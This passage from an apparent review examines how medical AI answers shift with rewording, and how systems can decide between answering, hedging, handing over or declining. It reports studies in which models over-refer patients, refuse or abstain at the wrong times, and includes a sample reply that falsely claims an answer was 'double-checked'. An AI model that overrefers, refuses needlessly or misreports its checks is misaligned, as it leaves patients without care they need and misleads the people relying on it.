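| Gemma 2 on MedQA | Questions | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer in all five wordings | 127 | 50 | 39% |
| Answer changed at least once | 73 | 30 | 41% |

Getting the same answer from all five wordings would have given a user no more reason to believe it. The model was very small and did only moderately better than guessing among four options, so the result is a reason for caution with weak models but can't be used to estimate how strong ones would do.

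Larger models can be consistently wrong too, particularly when a question resembles a familiar one. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 questions written to trigger habitual answers. One describes a patient who takes a blood thinner and has no brain, and offers a brain bleed as a tempting option. The researchers ran each question 15 times, varying the patient's age by up to ten days, a rewording that should not affect the answer. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52% right, while five physicians averaged 66%. Every leading model's answers were more consistent than its accuracy justified.

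In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested models outside medicine by sampling 50 answers to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the most common one was wrong 48% of the time. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1-mini agreed less but were about as accurate. Some of the agreement depended on the order of the options. After Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content as before on only 56% of the questions tested. A check that rewords a multiple-choice question but keeps the options in the same order would not detect this dependence.

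Reasoning before answering may make shared errors more common. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off in the same models and found that two independent wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on, in all ten comparisons. The extra matching did less harm than might be expected, because reasoning also left fewer questions on which a vote could change the result.

Asking a second model can help detect errors, but models share some of their mistakes. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 science questions that both got wrong, where chance would predict about 5. Still, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding disagreement between models to a model's disagreement with itself improved error prediction in nearly all combinations of models and question sets.

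A model's activations may also hold information that its answers don't. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate true from false answers to questions about common misconceptions, and got AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 small open models. Semantic entropy did far worse than the probes on these questions and about as well on standard ones. But a probe trained on one set of questions did little better than chance on another. Training it on several sets together improved its performance, but none of the sets consisted of clinical cases.

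### Testing a unanimous verdict

Wang and colleagues propose two further checks for questions on which all eight answers match. One compares the reasons given for the answer. A program extracts the concluding sentences from each of the eight explanations, and a small entailment model scores how strongly the conclusions in each pair support each other. The question's score is the average over all 28 pairs. The researchers expect explanations of a correct answer to cite the same mechanism each time, and explanations of a repeated mistake to give different justifications. The evidence for this is weak so far, with an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on the medical part of another exam set.

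The other check is a search for counter-evidence. The model writes two to four search queries to challenge its own verdict, the system retrieves up to eight documents, and the model answers eight more times using those documents. Its instructions are to change its answer only if the evidence justifies it. In one case, a patient who had been in hospital for a week after a stroke developed pneumonia. All eight original answers named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, the usual cause in people who catch pneumonia at home. The searches found documents on pneumonia caught in hospital, and all eight new answers named *Staphylococcus aureus*, which was correct.

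Across three exam sets, documents and an instruction to reconsider changed 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong majority verdicts and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. These changes depended on the documents' content. On MedQA, the instruction alone changed no verdicts, and irrelevant documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong ones.

The MedQA rates were 14.0% for wrong verdicts and 4.2% for right ones, which gives these approximate counts:

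| | Wrong verdicts | Right verdicts | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority changed its answer | 14 | 27 | 34% |
| Majority kept its answer | 86 | 619 | 12% |
| All unanimous verdicts | 100 | 646 | 13% |

A verdict that fails the counter-evidence check is much less trustworthy than before, although it is still right about two times in three. Passing the check makes a verdict hardly more trustworthy. Counting how many of the eight answers change is more informative than looking at the majority alone. The count had an AUROC of 0.642 on MedQA, and adding the comparison of reasons raised this to 0.685. The check took a median of 114 seconds per question, on top of 72 seconds for the original answers.

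The rates also depend on the model. Llama 3.1 8B changed 54.2% of its wrong verdicts on one set, but it also changed up to 28.3% of its right ones.

### A threshold with a guarantee

A score becomes a rule once the developer chooses a cut-off and the system answers only the questions above it. Wang and colleagues chose theirs so as to limit the selective risk, which is the error rate among the questions a system chooses to answer. Their procedure uses past questions with known answers:

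1. Score each past unanimous verdict on how well it survived counter-evidence and how well its reasons agreed.
2. Try 20 cut-offs, which let through the top 5% of verdicts, the top 10% and so on up to all of them.
3. For each cut-off, count the verdicts that pass and the errors among them. Calculate how likely it is to see so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit, here 15%.
4. Accept the cut-off only if that probability is below 0.00125. This is 5% divided by 40, because the procedure runs 20 tests on each of two groups of questions.
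5. Use the accepted cut-off that lets the most questions through.

The bar is high. If 200 past verdicts pass a cut-off, a true error rate of 15% would produce about 30 errors, and the procedure accepts the cut-off only if it finds 15 or fewer. In return it guarantees that

$$\Pr(\text{selective risk} \le 15\%) \ge 95\%$$

where the probability refers to the luck of which past cases the developer happened to collect. The guarantee holds however poor the score is. A poor score just means that the system answers fewer questions.

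Of the MedQA questions with a unanimous verdict, the rule let the system answer 55.3%, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. This is a modest improvement on the 13.4% error rate without any rule, and answering all of these questions would already have met a 15% limit. The rule held back almost half of them largely because about 370 past cases were too few to prove that the limit would be met. With 875 more cases, the system answered 89.2%. It could then also meet a 10% limit, but only by answering 21.9%.

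The guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same mix as the past ones. A hospital that calibrates on exam questions has no guarantee for patients' questions, and one that opens a new clinic may need to recalibrate. The limit also doesn't apply to each specialty separately. In emergency medicine, 26.2% of unanimous verdicts and 19.1% of the answers the rule allowed were wrong, though this comes from only 42 questions.

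Wang and colleagues tested three models of about 8 billion parameters, using only multiple-choice questions. They drew all eight answers from the same wording, so the results don't show how many of the 100 wrong verdicts a rewording would have exposed.

### Turning an agreement share into a probability

An agreement share of 0.75 means that the model gave the answer 75% of the time, not that the answer has a 75% chance of being right. Lowering the temperature can raise the share without making the answer more likely to be right, as in the made-up X-ray example. The share also depends on which wordings are used. Dropping the leading question from the ibuprofen check raised it from 0.75 to 0.875.

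To get a probability, a developer can look up how often past answers with a similar share were right. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past yes-or-no questions about drug combinations, with answers that pharmacists have confirmed. It puts each question to the model in five wordings, four times each, and records the share of the most common answer. These numbers are invented:

| Agreement share | Past questions | Most common answer right | Estimated probability |
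|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 600 | 522 | 87% |
| 0.90–0.95 | 180 | 135 | 75% |
| 0.70–0.85 | 120 | 72 | 60% |
| 0.50–0.65 | 100 | 52 | 52% |

With this record, the ibuprofen answer has about a 60% chance of being right, though the group contains only 120 questions, so the true figure could plausibly be between 51% and 69%. Even answers with full agreement are right only 87% of the time, and they account for 78 of the 219 wrong answers. The table's AUROC is 0.68, about the same as Wang and colleagues measured for agreement on MedQA, so even a signal of ordinary quality can leave the chance of being right this far from the share of answers that agree.

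The table is valid only for the model version, temperature, kinds of wording and number of repeats that produced it, so the hospital has to build a new one when any of them changes. The past questions also need to resemble the new ones. If they were mostly about textbook drug interactions, the 87% could be far too high for a patient with kidney disease who takes nine drugs.

Grouping by share alone can also hide a difference between the two answers. Suppose that in the third row, "avoid" was the most common answer for 70 questions and was right for 49, while "fine" was the most common for 50 and was right for 23. At the same agreement share, the probability of being right would be 70% for "avoid" and 46% for "fine". Splitting the table by answer bases each estimate on fewer cases, but the difference matters because a wrong "fine" can cause a serious bleed, while a wrong "avoid" usually means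 choosing another painkiller.

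## Choosing whether to answer, hedge, hand over or decline

To choose a response, a system needs to estimate the probability that its answer is right, the severity of each possible mistake, and the drawbacks of passing the question on.

### Weighing a wrong answer against a handover

Let $p$ be the probability that the leading answer is right, estimated from past questions and not copied from the agreement share. Let $L$ be the loss if that answer is wrong, and $H$ the loss from handing the question to a clinician or pharmacist. A loss is a number for how bad an outcome is, in any unit, as long as clinicians use the same unit throughout. If a right answer costs nothing, the expected loss from answering is $(1-p)L$, and the system should answer when

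$$(1-p)\,L < H, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{H}{L}$$

Handing a question over takes a clinician's time and delays the answer, and some patients never make the appointment. Clinicians also make mistakes. If a pharmacist is wrong 1% of the time and a mistake carries a loss of 20, those mistakes alone add 0.2 to $H$.

When some mistakes are worse than others, the system should compare every answer it could give, not just the leading one, and choose the response with the lowest expected loss. Here are three invented cases, each with an 80% chance that the leading answer is right:

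- The 67-year-old on apixaban asks about ibuprofen, and the leading answer is "avoid". Wrongly saying "avoid" costs 1 and wrongly saying "fine", which risks a serious bleed, costs 20. Asking a pharmacist costs 0.5.
- A hospital nurse asks which of two insulin doses to give. Too much can push the patient's blood sugar dangerously low and too little can leave it dangerously high, so either mistake costs 20. A doctor on the ward can decide soon, at a cost of 0.5.
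- A nurse at a remote clinic faces the same choice with a patient who is getting worse quickly. Waiting for a doctor costs 10.

| Case | Leading answer | Other answer | Handover | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 0.5 | Say "avoid" |
| Insulin on the ward | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 0.5 | Hand over |
| Insulin in an emergency | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 10 | Answer now and get help at once |

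The system should give the ibuprofen answer even though it changed with the wording. Answering "avoid" is better than handing over when "avoid" is more than 50% likely to be right, whereas "fine" would have to be more than 97.5% likely (1 − 0.5/20). The estimate of $p$ can therefore be rough. At 70%, the figure for "avoid" in the invented hospital record, the expected loss rises to 0.3 but the best response stays the same.

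On the ward, the system should give the nurse a dose only if it is more than 97.5% likely to be right. This is hard to establish, because even if the system had never made a mistake on such a question, the hospital would need 119 past cases to be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 2.5% (0.975¹¹⁹ ≈ 0.05). In the emergency, the threshold is 50%. The nurse can act and call for help at the same time, since only waiting for help risks harming the patient.

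The losses are the weakest part of the method because clinicians have to estimate them and may disagree. The exact numbers often don't matter, though. Raising the loss for a bleed from 20 to 200 wouldn't change the ibuprofen advice, and the loss for a handover on the ward would have to rise from 0.5 to 4 before the system should name a dose.

### Four simpler policies

A developer could avoid estimating losses by applying one policy to every question: always answer, always hedge, always hand over or always decline. There is a reasonable case for each.

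Silently returning the majority answer gives people with the same facts the same advice, however they word the question, and spares them a warning they may not know how to use. But it treats a 15-to-5 majority for "fine" the same way as a 15-to-5 majority for "avoid". Majorities are also wrong too often for high-stakes questions. Wang and colleagues found a 13.4% error rate on MedQA even when first-round answers were unanimous. At that rate, a penalty of 20 per mistake gives an expected loss of 2.7, more than five times the penalty for asking the doctor on the ward. Users may not catch the errors either. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered the diagnostic accuracy of physicians trained in AI by 14 percentage points.

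Hedging gives the user an answer and leaves the decision with them. Suppose that a hedge leads a share $h$ of users to check with a clinician, while the rest follow the answer. The expected loss is

$$h\,H + (1-h)(1-p)\,L$$

If a hedge prompts people to check at random, its loss lies between the loss from answering and the loss from handing over, so it is never the best of the three. A hedge helps when the people who check are mostly those for whom the answer is wrong. A doctor who can see the patient's kidney results may be able to tell whether the answer is wrong, but a patient who has never heard that kidney function matters probably can't.

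Always disclosing instability gives users information they can't get from a single exchange. A clinician who learns which wording changed the answer might notice that it suggests a different reading of the case. The drawback is the number of warnings. If answers disagreed 23.8% of the time, as they did when Yun and colleagues repeated a question word for word, a system that compared two answers per case would show a clinician nine or ten warnings in forty cases. Comparing twenty answers per case would produce more. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites earlier research on alert fatigue, in which clinicians overrode a large share of the warnings from medication software.

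Abstaining whenever answers conflict is easy to audit, and it suits questions where any mistake is serious and a clinician is close by. But it also discards many good answers, such as MedGemma's correct answers to most of the X-ray questions on which it flipped, and it doesn't catch mistakes the model makes under every phrasing.

The table compares expected losses in the three cases, assuming that half of users check after a hedge and that the AI always hands over when it abstains. Disclosure would have the same expected loss as a hedge if it led the same share of users to check.

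| Policy | Ibuprofen | Insulin on the ward | Insulin in an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the majority answer | 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 8.2 |
| Hedge | 0.35 | 2.25 | 7 | 9.6 |
| Hand over whenever answers conflict | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 11 |
| Choose the lowest expected loss | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.7 |

The totals depend on the mix of cases. On a ward where nearly every question resembled the one about the insulin dose, always handing over would do almost as well as using the full calculation.

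If a patient has no doctor at hand, abstaining may not hand the question to anyone. If the system declines the ibuprofen question and the patient then has a 50% chance of taking the tablets, the expected loss is 8.1 (half of 16 plus half of 0.2), about forty times the loss from saying "avoid". Distance from care also raises $H$, so the same model should answer more questions for this patient than for a hospital inpatient.

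A single handover is a small burden, but a clinician with forty cases may have time for only five. The AI should hand over the five with the largest expected loss, which are not necessarily the five whose answers change most when the question is rephrased. For example, an answer that is 95% likely to be right, where a mistake would do 20 units of harm, has an expected loss of 1. An answer that is 60% likely to be right, where a mistake would do 1 unit of harm, has an expected loss of 0.4 and can wait.

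### Advice that is sound whichever answer is right

Sometimes the system doesn't need to settle the question. It could tell the patient on apixaban to use paracetamol for now, if nothing else rules it out, and to ask a pharmacist before taking any ibuprofen. With invented losses for this advice, the options compare as follows:

| Advice | Loss if "avoid" is right | Loss if "fine" is right | Expected loss at p = 0.8 |
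|---|---|---|---|
| "Ibuprofen is fine" | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| "Avoid ibuprofen" | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Handover only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Paracetamol now, ask before taking ibuprofen | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.14 |

The loss from the combined advice is at most 0.3, whatever the value of $p$. This helps because $p$ comes from a limited number of past cases that may not resemble the new one.

Such advice isn't always available. A dose halfway between the two insulin doses could be too high or too low. Rechecking blood sugar in an hour may be sound either way if the patient is stable, but in the emergency it only adds delay.

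Listing advice for every possibility is also different from giving advice that fits them all. In an example from Hua and colleagues, a user wrote "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 told the user to lie down and sip water, listed more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, and then went through common causes. The questions that would determine which of these applied came only at the end, where a dizzy person could easily miss them.

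### Models rarely abstain at the right time

The calculations above belong in the software around the model. Models that make the choice themselves often make it badly. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested this with a benchmark called MedAbstain. They took 1,007 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions, and put each one to the models in four versions:

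1. The original question.
2. The original with an extra option to abstain.
3. The question with a key fact missing. GPT-4.1-mini picked the fact whose absence would do most to hide the right answer.
4. The question with the key fact missing and the option to abstain.

These are some of the abstention rates on AMBOSS, when the models had no worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step:

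| Model | Complete question | Key fact missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 3% |
| Phi-4 | 2% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56% | 66% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 82% to 65% when the key fact was missing, so it got about a third of those questions wrong without abstaining once. The other three GPT models never abstained on AMBOSS either. This may be partly because the models were told that exactly one option was correct and to make their best effort to select it. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

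Qwen2.5 7B had the opposite fault, abstaining on more than half of the complete questions. Adding the option lowered its accuracy on them from 46% to 25%. The missing fact only modestly changed how often it abstained, so its 66% is not a sign of good judgement.

A small human check of Qwen models supports the same conclusion. Annotators judged that abstaining was right for 38 of 49 questions with a missing fact. The model abstained on 5 of those 38, and on 2 of the other 11, which an expert could have answered. The sample is too small to distinguish the two rates (13% and 18%), but it gives no sign that the model abstained more often when it should have.

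GPT-4.1's probabilities changed when key facts were missing. Machcha and colleagues used conformal prediction, a method that lists enough options to include the right answer at least 90% of the time. When GPT-4.1 answered without reasoning first and had no option to abstain, the average list grew from 2.4 options to 3.3 after the key fact was removed. A separate program could hand the question over when the list is long, even if the model never abstains.

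The wording of the option to abstain also matters. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan et al., 2026) removed the right answer from difficult published cases and replaced it with an abstention option, alongside three wrong answers. GPT-5.2 chose the abstention option in about 50% of cases when it was worded "None of the Above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". These options differ in meaning, because "None of the Above" is the correct answer to such a question. Still, the model should have avoided the three wrong answers every time, and it was least likely to do so when the alternative resembled a handover.

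Models do better in some settings. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) has 1,500 questions about facts that a patient's record doesn't contain. Four models abstained on 70% to 91% of them when given the full record and on 88% to 99% when given only the latest visit, so a longer record made unsupported answers more common. Every question in this test called for abstention, so a model that always abstained would have scored 100%.

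### The harm from too much caution

Unnecessary referrals use up appointments that other patients need. Hua and colleagues cite research linking crowded emergency departments to delayed care and worse outcomes. To measure how often models refer people too readily, they wrote 500 cases based on real and simulated consultations, in which a patient reveals information in stages. At each stage the right response could be to ask a question, suggest self-care, recommend a routine appointment or send the patient for urgent care. They tested 11 models at 269 stages, with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Four of the results were:

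| Model | Missed care that the patient needed (146 stages) | Recommended care when it wasn't warranted (123 stages) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.5% | 56.9% |

Choosing between models also requires judging how harmful each kind of error is. GPT-5.5 missed needed care at 18 fewer stages than Claude Haiku 4.5 but recommended unwarranted care at 27 more. It is the better choice only if a missed referral is more than 1.5 times as harmful as an unnecessary one. That seems a safe assumption for most symptoms, but Claude Opus 4.7 made slightly fewer errors of both kinds than GPT-5.5, so some of GPT-5.5's extra referrals did not make patients safer.

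At 74 of the 123 stages where care wasn't warranted, the right step was to ask for more information. On average, the 11 models did this only 33.5% of the time. Many of the unnecessary referrals were therefore premature, and a question might have shown whether the patient needed a referral. The short instruction also changed the balance between missed care and unwarranted care. Without it, GPT-5.5 missed needed care 23.3% of the time and recommended unwarranted care 43.1% of the time.

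Rewording can make over-referral worse. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most of the five older models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and changing the patient's tone or gender often made them recommend it even more. On cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after rewording, the models' accuracy still fell by 1.3 to 14.2 percentage points, while individual physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points. A system that hands over more readily when a patient sounds anxious would send people with the same symptoms to different places.

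A clinical AI that is cautious about mild cases may not be cautious about serious ones. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes a test in which Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, 60 cases under 16 conditions each. The tool recommended care that was too urgent in 65% of non-urgent situations and not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of a less urgent recommendation by 11.7, according to *chatgpt under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, a summary on the medical site epocrates. That increase would raise a 10% chance to 57%.

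Models can also refer too little. *Dental-TriageBench* (2026) found that models referred dental patients to too few specialties, while human dentists referred slightly too often and missed much less. A developer has to measure whether a system refers too much or too little before adjusting it.

An outright refusal can harm a person as well as leave them without an answer. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which examines how users and professionals experience refusals in mental health conversations, warns that refusals can add to a person's distress and make it harder to reach care. A system that declines to answer someone in distress should at least offer a way to reach someone who can.

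### Sending a case to a reviewer

*Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses disagreement to decide which diagnoses need closer review. One AI agent interviews the patient. Five copies of a diagnosing agent then each list possible diagnoses, and a program calculates the semantic entropy of the names on a scale from 0 to 1. If the entropy exceeds 0.5, the system adds a warning and the rival diagnoses to the report for a "safety supervisor", which is another AI agent. The supervisor can reject a report up to three times, after which the system returns no diagnosis.

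A threshold of 0.5 would flag almost every case. Average entropy across the 150 simulated cases was 0.93, and since no case can exceed 1, at least 85% must have been above 0.5. At that rate, a clinician in the supervisor's place would get warnings on at least 34 of 40 cases. Part of the problem is that the formula pools the diagnoses from all five lists. If every copy gave the same three diagnoses, each diagnosis would make up a third of the pool, and the entropy would be 1 despite complete agreement.

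The tests did not include the supervisor, so there is no evidence on whether its reviews help. The full system scored 49.3%, against 38.0% for a simpler version, but a case counted as correct if any diagnosis in the pool matched, and five lists offer more chances of a match than one.

Wang and colleagues propose sending every question that their error-limiting rule holds back to a clinician, along with the counter-evidence and a record of which answers disagreed. With the error limit at 15%, the system could answer about 32% of MedQA questions, leaving about 68% for the clinician. They have not yet tested whether clinicians find the record useful.

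A single limit also makes sense only if the harm of a mistake relative to a handover is the same for every question. With a limit of 85% likely to be right, a mistake must always be 6.7 times as bad as a handover (1/0.15). The ratio is 40 for the ward nurse's insulin question and 2 in the emergency.

Another way to reduce unnecessary handovers is to let written guidelines, rather than the model, determine what care a patient needs. In telephone triage, nurses follow such guidelines to decide whether a caller needs an ambulance, an appointment or care at home. In *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026), a model selected the relevant guideline and answered its questions about the caller, and the guideline then determined the outcome. This raised accuracy from 47% to 95%. On one subset of cases, models without the guidelines chose overly urgent care up to 50% of the time, compared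 with at most 2% for the full system. The researchers work for the company that developed the system. The method requires a guideline that covers the problem, and rewording the call could still change how the model answers the guideline's questions.

### Matching the response to the situation

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The question has two reasonable readings, or lacks a fact that could change the answer | Ask, and meanwhile give any advice that is sound either way |
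| The answers differ only in phrasing or harmless detail | Answer normally |
| One answer does little harm if it is wrong, and the other could do serious harm | Give the cautious answer, unless the serious harm is very unlikely |
| Either mistake could be serious, and a clinician can respond in time | Hand over, with the conflicting answers attached |
| Either mistake could be serious, and waiting would be worse | Give the most likely answer now and get emergency help at once |
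| The patient can't reach a clinician soon, and it isn't an emergency | Give the safest useful advice and the signs that would make it urgent |
| The user is a clinician who can check the point quickly | Answer, and report what changed with the wording |
| All the answers agree, but past errors are too common for the stakes | Hand over anyway |
| A clinician will decide regardless, and the system's answer is little better than a guess | Abstain, and tell the clinician why |

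## What to say to the patient or clinician

For the 67-year-old on apixaban, the best response is to advise against ibuprofen and suggest paracetamol, even though 5 of the system's 20 answers were "fine". The system still has to decide how to word this advice and what to tell the patient about the five answers that disagreed. The wording can affect whether the patient follows the advice and whether they would notice if the advice were wrong.

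### Disclaimers, hedges and instability reports

| Statement | Example | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Generic disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes." | Nothing about this answer, because the same line appears under every answer |
| Hedge tied to a probability | "On similar past questions, this advice was right about 7 times in 10." | How far to trust this answer |
| Instability report | "The answer changed when the question suggested that ibuprofen was fine." | What makes the answer change |

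The AI should report that its answer changed with the wording, and explain why, even if it also gives a probability. A figure of 70% doesn't show whether the conflicting answers came from a leading question, in which case the reader can disregard them, or from a missing detail, which the reader can supply.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is whether someone acts on a particular answer. It cites earlier research in which permanent disclaimers and highlighted expressions of uncertainty reduced over-reliance on AI, though the effects varied between tasks and users. A disclaimer under every reply may make a patient warier of the system, but it doesn't help them decide which replies to act on.

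A useful instability report gives the leading answer, what changed it, which fact would settle the question and what to do in the meantime. A good reply to the patient could be:

> Don't take ibuprofen tablets with apixaban unless a doctor who knows you take apixaban has said you can. Taking them together raises the risk of serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually safer for knee pain, if you can normally take it. Keep taking your apixaban. This service asked your question in five ways, and most of the answers were to avoid ibuprofen. A few were that it was fine, mainly when the question's wording suggested that, so don't rely on those answers. Did you mean tablets or a gel? Has a doctor already approved taking it with apixaban? A pharmacist can help you check.

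The advice comes first so that a patient who stops reading after one paragraph still gets it. The line about continuing apixaban is there because a warning about bleeding could lead someone to stop taking it, which would raise their risk of a clot. The questions have their own paragraph because Sayres and colleagues found that people often miss questions scattered through a long reply.

A bad reply could give the same advice but hide the conflict:

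> Ibuprofen isn't recommended with apixaban. I've double-checked this, so you can be confident in it.

If the patient later asks "It's fine to take ibuprofen, right?", they may well be told it is, as happened three times out of four in the check. They would then have two confident, conflicting answers and no reason to prefer the safe one. Saying the answer was double-checked is also misleading, because the check found disagreement.

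Another bad reply would only alarm the patient:

> Warning: this AI gave conflicting answers about a potentially fatal drug interaction. Its advice may be unsafe. It should not be used to make medical decisions.

This doesn't say whether to take the tablets. A worried patient might stop the apixaban, and an impatient one might take the ibuprofen anyway.

A clinician can use more detail:

> I advise against oral ibuprofen with apixaban because of the bleeding risk. Paracetamol is an option to consider. Of 20 answers across five wordings of the question, 15 were "avoid" and five were "fine". Three of the "fine" answers followed a leading question that added no clinical facts, and the other two followed questions that didn't specify tablets or gel. I recommend withholding oral ibuprofen until you have checked the route, kidney function, previous bleeding and other drugs that affect clotting.

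The message "Avoid ibuprofen. Confidence: high" would hide the conflict from the clinician. "Output unstable (semantic entropy 0.81 bits), use clinical judgement" would be accurate but almost useless, because it omits which answers conflicted and what to check. The patient's version leaves out the counts because "15 of 20" is easy to misread as a 75% chance that the answer is right.

### How readers react to wrong advice

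Doctors often follow wrong advice when nothing in it signals doubt. In summer 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the original recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

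Doctors given the original recommendations scored an average of 84.9%, while those given the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The effect on doctors who read the wrong advice may have been larger still, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

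The trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, so it doesn't show that the doctors did worse than they would have alone. But the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that suggests they might have, because wrong AI advice lowered the participants' accuracy below their baseline.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Specialists may therefore also need a warning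 when an answer is doubtful.

None of this shows that a warning would work, since these experiments tested wrong advice and not ways of flagging it.

### How readers react to conflicting answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice when an AI contradicts itself. 308 US adults each saw eight difficult yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, with responses from a made-up AI that was wrong half the time. Participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it contradicted the answer. In one contradictory response, the AI said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

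The contradiction helped, but more than two-thirds of participants still accepted the wrong answer. The contradictions occurred naturally, in 3 of the 12 wrong explanations and none of the right ones, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also make people less likely to accept a right answer.

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, provide some evidence on this. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others said Germany. The table covers participants whose first guess differed from the answer given by most of their passages:

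| Passages | Adopted the AI's answer when it was right | Adopted the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three that conflicted | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Conflicting answers made people less likely to follow the majority, but by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. The groups are small, and everyone answered the same question. Still, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a matching result, in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept answers without improving accuracy. A patient who learns only that the answers about ibuprofen conflicted might be less likely to follow either "fine" or "avoid". This is a reason to tell them which answer is safer and why the other one appeared.

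Showing more answers doesn't necessarily help. Lee and colleagues found that participants scored slightly higher on questions about the text when two passages conflicted, after accounting for how many passages were correct and which came first. Conflict among three passages had no clear effect, perhaps because there was too much to read. The researchers suggest showing passages for the two most common answers, along with the share of outputs that support each. Some participants wrongly thought the passages differed because the AI had become confused or had looked up the wrong information. A report should therefore describe what changed in the question and not guess what happened inside the model.

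Stating the AI's certainty can have a small effect on people's confidence in their own decisions. In the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated that confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment in which showing the AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. In such cases the patient or clinician needs new information, such as a kidney test result or a pharmacist's opinion.

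Long explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation without sources raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, but also raised agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 82.8%. Links to sources were more useful. Without an explanation, they raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%. However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link.

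In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors often failed to improve their diagnoses, or made them worse, after seeing a biased response from a model. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. Giving the case for and against an answer may be better than arguing only one side. Si and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* that such contrastive explanations reduced over-reliance, but were not significantly better than search results.

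People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. For the ibuprofen question, asking "tablets or gel?" and linking to the apixaban leaflet is therefore likely to be more useful than writing three paragraphs on how the drugs interact. This inference is based on general-knowledge questions and diagnostic exercises, but patients deciding about their own treatment have more at stake and may read more carefully or be more easily frightened.

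### Claiming only the checks that took place

A model can write "probably" or "I'm fairly sure" without any measurement to support it. It can also sound confident about an answer that would change if the question were reworded. Its stated uncertainty can match the measured instability only if the software that tested the rewordings supplies the result.

The words also have to match the kind of evidence:

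| What the system did | What it can say |
|---|---|
| Answered once | "I haven't tested whether the wording affects this answer." |
| Repeated one wording 20 times | "The answer stayed the same when this question was repeated." |
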